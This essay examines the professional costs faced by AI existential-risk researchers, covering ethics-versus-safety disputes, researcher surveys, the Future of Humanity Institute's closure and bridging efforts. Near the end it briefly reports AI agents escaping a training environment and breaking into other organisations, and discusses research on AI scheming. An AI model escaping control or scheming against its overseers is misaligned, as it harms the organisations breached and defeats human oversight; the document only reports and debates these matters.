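The complaint that bears most directly on hiring is about a taboo that "will affect your job prospects". In *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, Bristow and Thorburn list it among the safety side's grievances against ethics scholars, but the unnamed speaker doesn't say who enforces the taboo and may not have meant ethics scholars at all. The quote comes from a 2023 Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and Deepa Seetharaman about how even technology leaders couldn't agree on the threat from AI. Bristow and Thorburn also cite the article as one of many calls for more nuance, which suggests that it isn't mainly about one camp punishing the other. The speaker describes what people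 expect to happen, not a job that anyone lost, but such an expectation can keep a student away from a subject even if it is wrong.

David Krueger is clearer about who looked down on the field. He told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and the people worried about existential risk, as "very fringe". In *Facing ai extinction*, Krueger (2023) had already asked why so many current AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity. Both remarks are about his own colleagues in AI, as are his memories of conference small talk ten years earlier. Krueger is now a professor at Montreal, so the subject didn't end his career, but a journalist who interviews only professors would miss anyone whose career it did end.

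Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard and was about to become a professor at Boston University, compared academics' attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger had met the same suspicion when strangers treated him like a cult member. Saphra was talking about academics in general, but some ethics scholars have also called concern about extinction a pseudo-religion, so the comparison alone can't show whether a suspicious colleague is an ethics scholar. The difference might hardly matter in a job interview, since a committee that thinks a candidate is out to recruit people will worry about the candidate's future students either way.

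Some of the distrust comes from how safety researchers work. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some claims made on the forum lead established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little and feel very sure. He also wrote that safety researchers outside universities say they don't publish in the usual machine learning venues because they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write such papers, or are too busy. Researchers who go five years without publishing there will have few refereed papers to show a hiring committee.

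Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise observes that even experts are often skeptical of research on catastrophic risk, and that the online debate has become tribal. Field gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling. Gebru has used "doomer", but an accelerationist wants companies to build AI faster, which few ethics scholars want, so much of this abuse comes from a separate dispute over how fast to build AI.

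None of these people describes a decision by a hiring committee. On the ethics side, Gebru and Mitchell can each name a company job they lost, and Fortune (2023) described Mitchell as "forced out" of hers.

### Students and the market for safety research

Saphra also called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and said academia is "not hurting for students". Applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. According to Transformer, MATS's admission rate is close to Harvard's.

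The accusations of 2023 and 2024 plainly didn't empty the field. They may have slowed its growth, but we can't tell from the application numbers, because ChatGPT appeared at around the start of this period and would have drawn applicants to almost any programme on AI. A topic can also be very popular with 24-year-old applicants but unpopular with the professors who will vote on their permanent appointments ten years later. Donors close to effective altruism fund MATS, so a professor who accepts the ideology charge might hold the fellowship against a job applicant.

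Many safety researchers never apply for university posts. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and Krueger says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Non-profit organisations also hire. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to organisations and researchers working on the transition to advanced AI. If a faculty has few existential risk researchers, it may have turned them down, or they may have gone elsewhere for the money or for access to the best models.

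An applicant's reputation among ethics scholars probably matters little for jobs inside the safety community, where reputation within the community matters a great deal. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet". This helps applicants with connections in the community, and it is also why losing collaborators and mentors, as Cremer and Kemp did, can badly damage a career in a small field.

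The boom has also caused some resentment among researchers in natural language processing, who complain that newcomers to interpretability research ignore the mainstream venues and then rediscover existing methods. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the subject's appeal by saying that students need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and "there is free pizza". A safety researcher could easily lose a vote in a language processing department over this dispute about citations.

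Ethics scholars' main complaint about AI safety's work with students is that it is too effective. According to Bristow and Thorburn, they think the safety side is better at recruiting college students, and they fear that it will "hijack" the conversation and supply staff to the companies that cause present harms. For both points Bristow and Thorburn cite a July 2023 Washington Post article by Nitasha Tiku about the fixation on an AI apocalypse at Stanford and other elite universities. The imaginary undergraduate in Ahmed and her colleagues' study, who goes from a reading group to a job at an AI company, illustrates the same worry. The worry is reasonable, because a group that offers a 19-year-old a reading list, career advice and introductions to funders can shape her choice of subject before she has taken a single course on the social effects of technology.

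Bristow and Thorburn record no case of a university closing an AI safety society or cutting its funding, or of a member losing a doctoral place or a reference. Students may still leave the society off their CVs just in case.

An experiment could test whether showing an interest in AI safety hurts prospective doctoral students. Economists have long sent employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, to detect racial discrimination. Someone could likewise write to professors as a prospective doctoral student, mentioning a student society for AI safety in some emails, one for AI ethics in others and a robotics club in the rest. If 60% of professors answered the robotics student and 50% the safety student, about 390 emails of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing replies from computer science with replies from the social study of technology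 would give some idea of who was responsible for it. The professors couldn't consent in advance, and a reply to an email isn't an offer of a place, but the results would still be much better evidence than an anonymous remark about a taboo.

### How colleagues see the risk

Without such an experiment, surveys of AI researchers at least show how unusual a candidate's worries would seem to interviewers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London ran the largest and reported it in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, then invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, to respond between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations.

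One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. A researcher then sorted the answers into about 50 categories, assigning each answer up to three.

| Main worry | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 |
| Misuse | 9.9% | 368 |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 327 |
| Jobs | 7.1% | 264 |
| Hype | 5.1% | 190 |
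| Bias | 4.5% | 167 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. It does show that most AI researchers don't think of extinction first, but the question allowed only one main worry, and there were so many categories that every share is small. Only about 40 more people named bias, the classic subject of AI ethics, than named existential risk. On these numbers, a candidate who works on biased algorithms would seem almost as eccentric as one who works on extinction, but it would be wrong to conclude that computer scientists think bias is imaginary. Some of the answers under alignment, control and disempowerment also describe the kind of danger that existential risk researchers study.

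Karanam adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry. She coded the answers herself. She thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a niche Silicon Valley ideology into more general use. Answers differed more by whether respondents thought AGI was inevitable. About half did, and they were more likely than the rest to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). A candidate's reception may therefore depend on whether the hiring committee expects AGI, whatever its members think of longtermism.

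AI researchers appeared far more worried in another survey. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them answered 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective.

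The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, against its own 15%, and threw out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 people they analysed are 4.3% of those invited. They excluded anyone who hadn't ticked the consent form. At either rate, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, and Dietterich's refusal shows one way that can happen.

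Both results can be true of the same people, because someone may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud next year. Suppose a university drew a hiring committee of five at random from the London respondents who answered the question. The chance that at least one member had named existential risk as their main worry would be

1 − 0.966⁵ ≈ 16%.

If it drew the committee from the AI Impacts respondents instead, the chance that at least one member put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more would be

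1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

A candidate would therefore seldom meet anyone who shares their priorities, but would almost always meet someone who thinks the danger is possible. Neither team asked how researchers would treat a colleague who works on it.

Opinion about the pace of development may have shifted since then. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of the London respondents said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Comparing the two results doesn't measure change, because someone who opposes maximum speed may be happy with the present speed, and "frontier" covers only the most advanced systems. How much weight the new figure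 deserves also depends on who answered and how the question was worded, which made such a difference in the two older surveys. Respondents may also want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks rather than existential risk. Still, a hiring committee would find it harder to treat a candidate as a crank for wanting a slowdown if half its members wanted one too.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

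On 16 April 2024 Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 and which had done more than any other university centre to make existential risk an academic subject. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) tells the institute's story largely through people who worked there, and Bostrom has put the chapter on his website. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the philosophy faculty in 2018, declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement, so the book gives the institute's side much more fully than Oxford's.

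The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but its researchers didn't have to teach and felt less and less pressure to publish in journals. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A don from another department had the impression that the philosophers had a low opinion of the institute. Cremer, a former research scholar there, thought a good part of its work was low quality.

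The institute and the university also fought over administration. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher, counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In late 2020 the university stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Staff believed this was meant to throttle their work. They asked Open Philanthropy, their biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. By their account, Oxford did not appreciate this. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the institute's scholars programme, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management, including his neglect of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty. By June 2022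 the institute had shrunk to the size it had been five years earlier.

All this happened before Bostrom's old email was widely known. He had sent it to the Extropians mailing list in 1996, at age 23. In it he called the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" true, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would take such a sentence. Torres found the email. Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish it, so he published it himself in January 2023, with an apology that repudiated it as disgusting. He also wrote that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability. Torres and other critics treated the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism rests on eugenics. Some of Bostrom's staff also disliked the apology.

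Oxford suspended Bostrom and investigated him. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

Bostrom's suspension is a documented professional loss, and it followed directly from the actions of a leading critic. But it was a response to an email he had written about race, and a climate scientist who had written the same email would probably have faced an investigation too. His subject explains who found the email and how they interpreted it. It was his staff who suffered because of their subject, or at least because of where they had chosen to study it. They had written nothing offensive, yet for months they couldn't talk to their director, and the university wouldn't discuss the institute's future with them because that was the director's business.

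Nobody has shown that the email caused the closure. Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It also acknowledged the institute's contribution and said it expects other Oxford researchers to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and, when he asked about the email, that it had played no part. Oxford hasn't contradicted him. Universities don't always give their real reasons, and Oxford might have cited management to avoid another argument about race. But the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email came out, so the email can't have started the decline. Toby Ord, one of the institute's best-known philosophers, called its closure "over-determined" at a wake in an Oxford pub.

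Other people blame the closure of Bostrom's institute on dislike of effective altruism. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared a building with the institute in its last years, thought the university had "a weird beef" with the movement that could only come from a personal grudge. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's companies in late 2022 had embarrassed the movement. But the same faculty housed the Global Priorities Institute, which employed MacAskill and outlived Bostrom's institute. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for academics to understand. If the faculty had simply wanted to be rid of longtermists, it would have had little reason to keep the Global Priorities Institute.

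Most of the researchers found work in the same field. Some joined AI companies, think tanks or government agencies. Sandberg moved to a research institute in Stockholm, and Ord joined MacAskill at a non-profit in Oxford with no tie to the university. Bostrom said he had had enough of academia. Oxford announced a new laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy for "big-picture thinking" about AI within four months of the closure, with an entirely different staff.

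## How researchers on AI risk have responded, from 2016 to 2026

By 2024, when Oxford closed Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, researchers on AI risk had spent almost a decade looking for ways to deal with skeptical colleagues. Their earliest approach was to describe their work without dwelling on extinction.

### Recasting the work as engineering

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that much of the public discussion of AI accidents had been about extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, and agreed with some critics that the scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend, and sorted accidents by cause. The designers may have chosen the wrong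 objective, or they may know the right one but find it impractical to check the system against it often. Even with the right objective, the system may do damage while it is still learning or when it meets conditions that its training didn't cover.

If an engineer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, the robot may knock over a vase on the way. The engineer could penalize the robot for any difference between the room's present and original states, but then it would also try to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box. A referee can check this reasoning without having an opinion on human extinction. Amodei and colleagues nevertheless expected such problems to matter more as AI became more capable.

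In a newsletter post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger dates the term "AI safety" to around 2015. He sees it as an attempt to make research on existential risk respectable by grouping it with work such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. He thinks this partly worked, but it also let people who did not work on extinction use the label. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI safety institute, the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher, a term others in the field had promoted to undo this dilution of the label. More recently, someone told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

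A new label therefore seems to protect researchers only temporarily, because colleagues eventually learn that it refers to extinction. It may even shift the professional harm to researchers who still say "extinction", since they now look odd beside colleagues in their own field.

Recasting the work also let ethics scholars compare it with real accidents, as Raji and Dobbe (2024) did at the AI Now Institute in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could already check on operators afterwards but rarely did, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", where a safety researcher might see a problem of absent supervision. Researchers on "safe interruptibility" try to guarantee that people can override a system. The driver in a fatal Tesla crash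 in 2016 could have overridden the autopilot, but had come to rely on it too much to act in time. Raji and Dobbe conclude that a technical malfunction is rarely the main cause of an accident. They also want researchers to count the harm companies do in building a system, for example by underpaying the people who label disturbing images.

Raji and Dobbe's criticism is serious, but it differs from the three charges. They complain that safety research leaves out managers, drivers and annotators, and a safety researcher can respond by studying them. Recasting probably reduces the professional cost for people whose work really is about such accidents, but it helps less if the argument depends on machines that nobody has built.

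### Hobbhahn's advice on wording

Marius Hobbhahn tried much the same approach in person as a graduate student in Tübingen. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, some of them in front of a poster that invited questions about AI safety. People took him less seriously if he began with existential risk. They were more interested if he began with a technical problem, such as finding out what happens inside a neural network, and many of these conversations still turned to extinction after half an hour. He recommends sending academics papers instead of blog posts, and found *Concrete Problems* to be one of the most useful texts. He also advises explaining why some people work on the subject but not trying to convert the listener, because someone who feels pressed may think of Jehovah's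 Witnesses.

Hobbhahn found that the more senior his listeners were, the more likely they were to dismiss the problem quickly, though he had talked to only a handful of professors. Students knew that working on AI safety might make it harder to publish or to be credible with other academics. They often cared most about how to combine the subject with an academic career. Hobbhahn doesn't mention anyone raising eugenics or the neglect of present harms, and some people thought AI safety was the same as fairness research. The closest he comes to the ethics scholars' criticism is a worry that academics might see the field as "billionaire-driven BS". He wrote in October 2022, before the open letters and the TESCREAL argument, so his advice mostly addresses the older indifference within machine learning.

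Hobbhahn's evidence is informal. He didn't compare different openings systematically, and both his pitch and the AI systems he was talking about improved over the years. One commenter objected that not mentioning existential risk would preserve the misunderstandings he complained of. Hobbhahn replied that he only meant people shouldn't start with it. That is sensible in a conversation but harder to apply to a paper, because a referee who sees no mention of extinction until the last page may suspect the author of hiding it.

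Another drawback Hobbhahn noticed was that many researchers preferred to describe their existing work as AI safety instead of changing what they worked on. He admits he had done this too. If enough people do so, the field will look more respectable without much more research on existential risk.

### Cooperation without agreement

Other researchers hoped to work with their critics. Baum (2016) observed that many people in AI reacted badly to talk of superintelligence, and quoted Crawford's complaint about distraction. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) proposed that "presentists" and "futurists" reconcile based on their shared interest in AI.

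Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, offered each side a practical reason to read the other's work. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about the present because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could affect what happens later. People worried about the present, they argued, could benefit from the other side's forecasts and contingency planning, though many ethics scholars consider such forecasts guesswork.

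In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, presented at AIES, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the problem because people used them for four different things: how advanced an AI system is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain these are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, and they don't always go together. For example, algorithms in use today could make inequality permanent, and researchers may neglect this long-term effect of a present system because it belongs to neither camp.

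Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the confusion with a dispute from 2016. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was over whether work on the risk was important and feasible now. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to state such assumptions openly. An author can do this in a paragraph, and a referee who disagrees can then say which assumption is wrong.

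Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, thought the two communities could act together even if they never agreed on their reasons. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who can't settle a deep disagreement but face an urgent practical problem agree on what to do and leave aside why. Stix and Maas say such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

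They suggest four areas for AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military uses, disinformation, and systems that governments or companies could use to watch and steer people. People worried about surveillance today could support limits on such systems, as could those who fear that a future regime might use them to make its values permanent.

Stix and Maas also offer historical examples. In 2003 a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley helped to establish an image of nanotechnology as a field split into two irreconcilable camps. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to common policy goals and helped to prepare the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. These cases are suggestive, but a few chosen examples can't show how much unity mattered. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their own proposal has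 risks. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy, or settle on a principle so vague that nobody has to do anything.

The 2023 pause letter shows why the proposal is hard to carry out. The Future of Life Institute wanted several of the same rules as Gebru and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors, but it also gave its reasons, which they thought did harm. The kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind would have had to leave those reasons out. Anyone who accepts the hype charge will find it hard to treat talk of extinction as a colleague's private motive, because they believe the talk itself helps the companies.

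Roytburg and Miller count broad support for the 2023 moratorium as common ground, although Gebru and her co-authors didn't ask for a pause. Roytburg and Miller's technical examples are better. Ethics scholars who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability both deal with models that nobody fully understands. Accountability and scalable oversight both concern how people can supervise a complex system.

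Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI governance at Cambridge, gave examples of cooperation in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had written papers with Cave on ethics and justice, and their colleague Haydn Belfield had begun a project with Kerry McInerney on the global politics of AI. He also pointed to AI Now's call for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, which he thought could almost as easily have come from a safety-minded group. He didn't expect to win over the most hostile people on either side. He said some safety researchers would always regard work on justice as a trivial waste of time.

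### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to make such cooperation permanent. The non-profit was founded in 2024, and Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists Stuart Russell as its president. ICT4Peace, which took part in the association's first conference, says it ran for two days at the OECD's conference centre in Paris in February 2025. The second conference, held a year later at UNESCO, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

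Ethics scholars have a real part in the association. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a 2026 panel with presentations on human rights, democratic values and social norms. The German research centre DFKI helped organise a workshop there on interdisciplinary collaboration. CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with the association, lists Margaret Mitchell as a member of its community committee. In 2023 Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people don't have, so her membership is better evidence of contact with ethics scholars than the association's name is.

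Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite IASEAI as an example of bridging already under way. But they also describe conferences where each community states its priorities on its own panel and nobody asks awkward questions, and attendance figures don't show whether IASEAI's conferences are like this. Joint papers would be better evidence of bridging. The association could lower the professional cost if researchers who meet there later referee one another's papers, because referees would find it harder to dismiss a subject as a cult's after working on a committee with people who study it.

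### Reasons to refuse

An ethics scholar can decline to cooperate with AI safety researchers without any ill will, because the two fields had little unity to begin with. AI safety grew out of worries about superintelligence, and AI ethics grew out of critical theory and the social study of technology. People often call the divide a schism, though that word suggests that a single community broke apart.

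Emily Bender (2026) raises a more basic objection. In *Artificial Intelligence*, she denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future. She treats it as an idea people have used to allocate resources and organise their relations with each other. Baum wanted to reconcile the factions through their shared interest in AI, but in Bender's view AI is not a single thing they could share an interest in. She and a safety researcher could still both support a rule about documenting training data, though they would probably disagree about what to call the systems it covered.

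Some critics may reasonably want an acknowledgement before they cooperate. If AI Now is right that the people most vocal about existential risk helped speed up the industry, an ethics scholar has good reason to ask who benefited from their warnings before signing anything with them. A safety researcher can acknowledge that OpenAI and Anthropic drew money and talent from this concern and still think the danger is real. The researcher would give up little by saying so and might earn some trust. Demanding an apology from a student who entered the field in 2025 would be less fair.

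Ethics scholars can also lose something by cooperating. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may mention the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. They add that keeping the communities apart may preserve independent lines of research. If a safety researcher adds a paragraph on bias to please a referee and then forgets about it, critics have a good reason to refuse to cooperate next time.

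### Answering in public

In June 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued in the Munk Debate that AI poses an existential risk. Their opponents were Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell (not to be confused with Margaret Mitchell, also a computer scientist). Häggström, who counts Melanie Mitchell as an ethics scholar, found her pairing with LeCun awkward, because LeCun opposes the caution that safety researchers and ethics scholars usually share. Melanie Mitchell called the risk "just science fiction". Häggström replied that someone in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing in 1969.

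His essay of June 2024 is one of the fullest public replies. He had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that the calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics scholars. He says that whether the distraction charge is fair depends above all on whether the risk is real, and complains that the critics rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling ethics problems. The result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's, though it too concerns public opinion, not jobs or grants.

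Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of misleadingly cutting a quotation from Hinton. Hinton had called replacement by a digital intelligence a more serious threat than biased AI, but added that bias was already doing harm and needed urgent attention. By Häggström's account, which anyone can check, Gebru and Torres left out that second part, the last 14 words of the quotation.

The weaker part of his reply is about the critics' psychology. He suggests that some have joked about the *Terminator* films so often that they now believe safety research is silly. Others, he thinks, are so used to seeing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups that they struggle to make sense of a danger to everyone. He admits this is speculation, but it explains the critics' views by their background, and safety researchers object when Gebru and Torres do the same to them. Ethics scholars who have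 just read it may be unreceptive to his closing appeal to unite against people who want AI companies to race ahead without restraint.

Häggström advises other researchers concerned about AI risk to talk less about longtermism. He sees no need to bring in people who might live thousands of years from now if AI could kill everyone within years. But he still considers the longtermist argument valid and has only become less keen on using it in public. A critic who already suspects safety researchers of hiding their ideology could quote this as an admission. The advice works better for the many researchers who never accepted longtermism.

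Krueger jokes that ethics scholars hate safety researchers because they mistake them for accelerationists, that accelerationists hate them because they mistake them for ethics scholars, and that safety researchers just want to be friends with everyone. He gave ethics scholars a clearer answer in November 2026 by signing the statement against Anthropic, which a critic can hardly call free advertising.

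Public replies probably do little to persuade the people who made the charges, but they are more useful to a member of a hiring committee who has heard only one side. Researchers who reply also become more closely identified with a camp. Bristow and colleagues note that scholars of conflict have long regarded division into camps as a risk factor for escalation, so a reply that attacks the other side's character may make the next researcher's position worse.

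### Ó hÉigeartaigh's note of caution

Some people on the safety side had misgivings about the publicity of 2023. On 7 June, about a week after the extinction statement, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) worried in *A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage* that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and the harms that ethics scholars had predicted, and the warnings of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had repeated them would be embarrassed and hard to persuade again, just as the real danger approached.

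Anyone who warns of an unlikely catastrophe will probably have to explain later why it didn't happen. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that there won't be one. Even if the forecast was reasonable, colleagues will remember the warning better than the probability attached to it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh advised people to say plainly that they didn't know when the danger would arrive, and that it could well be decades away. He also advised them not to gloat about winning the public debate, which they might lose again within five years, or needlessly antagonise ethics scholars, who might by then seem to have been right. He wanted the two sides to work together on outside evaluation of AI models, licensing, liability and oversight of large technology companies.

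Commenters on the note mostly discussed whether people would feel misled. Some thought AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few would accuse anyone of raising a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another commenter expected the public to enjoy AI's benefits, see little of the harm that safety researchers feared, and complain that "doomers" had slowed something wonderful. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that hedging could weaken the message if the danger was close, but thought most of his other suggestions had little downside either way.

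Events up to December 2026 have favoured the commenters who expected AI to stay impressive. AI agents have escaped a training environment and broken into other organisations, and more than half of the AI researchers in one survey want to slow or stop frontier development, so the warnings of 2023 don't look silly now. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice was sound even if his timelines were too long. An author who admits uncertainty gives a referee who dislikes unsupported probabilities less to complain about, and sounds less like a company describing its next product. Of all the responses, this may reduce the professional cost with the least sacrifice, although it can't satisfy someone who objects to the topic itself. It also attracts less attention, because newspapers prefer confident predictions.

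### Building institutions outside universities

Many safety researchers have also stopped depending on universities for jobs, money and readers. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a separate system in which young researchers train, find grants and publish without leaving the community. Adam Gleave, founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, says university computer science isn't set up to train the largest models, which in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. American federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, so organisations have turned to donors worried about advanced AI.

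Academic publishing can also be too slow for safety researchers. In 2022 Hobbhahn told them that it would be foolish to ignore academia. He now runs Apollo Research, a non-profit, and complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he says is like three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

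None of these people mentions Gebru, Bender or the three charges. The separate institutions seem to have grown mainly because of money, computing power and haste, and perhaps because computer scientists had long considered the subject fringe. Even so, they protect researchers from hostile ethics scholars, since a non-profit can hire someone without a faculty committee's approval and forum posts don't have to pass peer review.

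Leaving academia spares researchers much of the immediate professional harm. But it may hurt them later, when a university asks for refereed papers, and the students who remain have fewer professors to supervise them. Leaving also makes researchers more dependent on their own community's good opinion, and Cremer and Kemp's experience shows how damaging it can be to lose that.

The separate institutions also provide evidence for the complaint that AI safety is a closed group. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and once worked at OpenAI. He now leads safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Transformer's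 sources thought people generally handled such ties in good faith, and any small field has some. Still, ethics scholars can fairly question whether these testers are independent enough to keep the companies honest.

Publication can be just as closed. Newcomers who want to join the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers discuss their work, have to win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A scholar of labour or discrimination with useful ideas about supervising AI would first have to build a reputation on a site whose culture many ethics scholars distrust.

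Insularity can affect the science too. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare recent studies of scheming by AI models with the studies of ape language about 50 years ago. In their view, much of the work on scheming comes from a tight-knit, overlapping group of authors who already expect superhuman AI soon and may read too much into a model's behaviour. The critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. A safety organisation could post its results online at once and then send them to referees who don't share its expectations. People who think they have only two years left may not want to spend three months on review.
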